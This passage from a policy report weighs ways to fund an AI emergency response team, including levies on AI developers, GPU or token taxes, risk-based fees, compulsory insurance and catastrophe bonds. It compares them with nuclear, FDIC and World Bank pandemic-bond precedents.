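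Charging several AI companies after an accident could make an emergency fee more credible. If five companies were each legally bound to pay $800 million after an AI emergency, a response firm owed $4 billion could collect $3.2 billion even if the company responsible went bankrupt. The arrangement is vulnerable because there are so few companies, and one emergency could frighten customers and investors away from all five at once. The nuclear industry can spread the cost over dozens of reactors that would probably keep selling electricity.

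A charge like this also doesn't fund any preparation before an accident. The nuclear industry funds that through a separate levy, which is probably the closest existing model for AI readiness. Reactor owners pay yearly fees for a federal programme that helps communities near power stations plan for an accident and rehearses the response with them. The programme costs somewhat more than $30 million a year, a small sum next to the $16 billion.

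### Levies proposed for AI

Obernolte and Trahan's draft contains the nearest AI equivalent. According to the summary from Trahan's office, CAISI could charge fees to large AI developers and to the independent organisations that would audit them. A large developer is one that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The fees would support CAISI's general work, so Congress would have to reserve part of them for a response team if it wanted one.

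Some proposals would tax computing power instead. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, should fund safety research. Jones had calculated that reducing AI risk could justify spending at least 1 percent of national income a year. A tax of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million on every $100 billion of chips, more than enough to fund the hypothetical response team.

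Economists commonly object that taxing something businesses use to make other things distorts how they produce without targeting the harm. A hospital would pay the same tax on its chips as a company training a dangerous model. Chip buyers could also move their data centres abroad if only one country imposed the tax, although few would bother at 0.1 percent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" in 2025 that might take 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models. He wanted to share the gains with people who lost out to automation, not pay for emergencies. Other groups would compete for the revenue from any general AI tax, and unemployed workers would be more visible as voters than the staff of an idle response team.

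Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a scheme closer to deposit insurance. The government would cover AI developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers, and developers would pay mandatory fees based on risk. To estimate that risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own, using a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. The fees would help fund safety research. They could also fund a response team, though this is an inference from the proposal.

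The problem is that developers would help set their own fees. The scoring method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the other experts predicted. That may work if experts answer independently, but there is less reason to trust it if most of them work for a few companies that would all benefit from a low estimate.

### Charging by revenue, compute or risk

In a hypothetical example, three companies must together raise $80 million a year for a response team. Which company pays the most depends on how they are charged.

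| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly compute spending | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of assessed risk | 20 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| Fee by revenue (0.1 percent) | $50 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| Fee by compute (0.16 percent) | $32 million | $32 million | $16 million |
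| Fee by risk | $16 million | $40 million | $24 million |

A levy on revenue is the easiest to check, because companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors. It also charges more to companies that can pay more. At its sales rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone could have paid for the team with 0.25% of its revenue. But careful companies get no discount, and a company that builds a powerful model without selling it pays nothing.

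Compute follows the development of powerful models more closely. An auditor can count chips, but a levy based on a simple count would charge safety research at the same rate as training a more dangerous model. Companies that learn to build equally capable models with less computing power would also pay less, leaving the fund short as methods improved.

A charge based on assessed risk gives companies the best reason to be careful, provided the assessment is right. Banks have failed often enough for the FDIC to check its ratings against actual failures. An AI regulator would have few emergencies to learn from, and its ratings would invite the same disputes as the accreditation of power plants.

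One compromise is to follow the FDIC, which multiplies a measure of a bank's size by a rate that depends on risk. An AI regulator could charge 0.1 percent of revenue and double the rate for any company that failed a surprise halt test. Company B would then pay $50 million instead of $25 million until it fixed its controls. The test covers only part of the danger, but its result would be harder for a company to dispute than an expert's opinion. The fund should not rely on this extra income for salaries, because it would disappear when companies improved.

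### What insurance pays for

Insurance pays for a loss after it happens. Suppose an AI company buys cover for up to $1 billion of harm, and the chance of an emergency that causes that much harm is 2 percent a year. The insurer expects to pay out an average of $20 million a year and charges somewhat more. The premium adds to the insurer's reserves but doesn't pay to train responders.

An insurer can make readiness a condition of cover. Many cyber insurance policies already come with a hotline and a list of approved security firms, which works like a retainer. How much readiness an insurer will demand depends on how much it could lose. If an emergency has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion of harm, a response team that would prevent all of it half the time would save society an average of $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the team would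 save the insurer only $10 million a year, so the insurer might insist on a $5 million retainer but not an $80 million team. If the team could only reduce the harm to $5 billion, the insurer would save nothing, because it would still pay the full $1 billion.

A law can require more than insurers would. US nuclear regulators require most power stations to have about $1.06 billion of property insurance, or as much as is generally available, and after a serious accident the owner must first spend the payout on making the reactor safe and cleaning it up. The rule guarantees money for activation even if the owner is in financial trouble. A similar insurance policy for AI could pay responders before it paid the developer for lost business.

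Several scholars and companies want insurers to play a larger part in regulating AI. Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that AI developers should face strict liability and have to buy insurance, with more coverage required as their models' dangerous abilities increase. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. Its founders point to fire insurers, which lost money when buildings burned and so helped spread safer building practices.

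Critics doubt that this history will repeat itself. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) argue that insurers often do little to reduce risk, partly because a competitor can copy good safety advice or undercut a demanding policy. Josephine Wolff's *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) found little sign that cyber insurance had made policyholders more secure. Insurers had poor data on which precautions worked, and attackers kept changing their methods. Both problems would probably be worse for AI.

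Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in one AI model that caused thousands of claims at once. If insurance were compulsory, insurers could therefore force companies out of business by refusing to cover them, unless the government covered the largest losses.

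### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond gets the money for a disaster from investors instead of an insurer. Suppose investors place $200 million in a safe account for three years. They earn ordinary interest, and the organisation that wants protection pays them another 8 percent, or $16 million, a year. If a defined disaster occurs during that time, the organisation receives the $200 million and the investors lose it. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

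The money is there from the start, so there is no risk of an insurer going bankrupt before it pays. But with a 2 percent yearly chance of a payout, the organisation would pay $16 million a year for an average payout of $4 million a year. A national government that can borrow $200 million overnight has little reason to pay that much, but a nonprofit response organisation, which couldn't borrow in a crisis, might have reason to.

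Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2025). They hope investors would demand higher payments from companies with weak safety practices, giving managers a financial reason to improve. This depends on whether investors can tell good practices from bad ones without any history of AI catastrophes. In a disaster severe enough to shut down financial markets, the money might be hard to reach or of little use.

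The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how much depends on the conditions for a payout. In 2017 the bank raised $320 million from investors, with further cover from related contracts, to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid out nothing because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. COVID-19 met the conditions only in April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. The payout of about $196 million was shared among 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each, and the bank didn't issue a second round of bonds.

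The bond's designers chose a strict trigger so that investors could calculate their risk and nobody could manipulate the result. An AI bond would also need a strict trigger, such as an official declaration or a minimum number of affected organisations. In July 2026, a bond that required large, proven losses would have paid nothing while responders were trying to prevent those losses.
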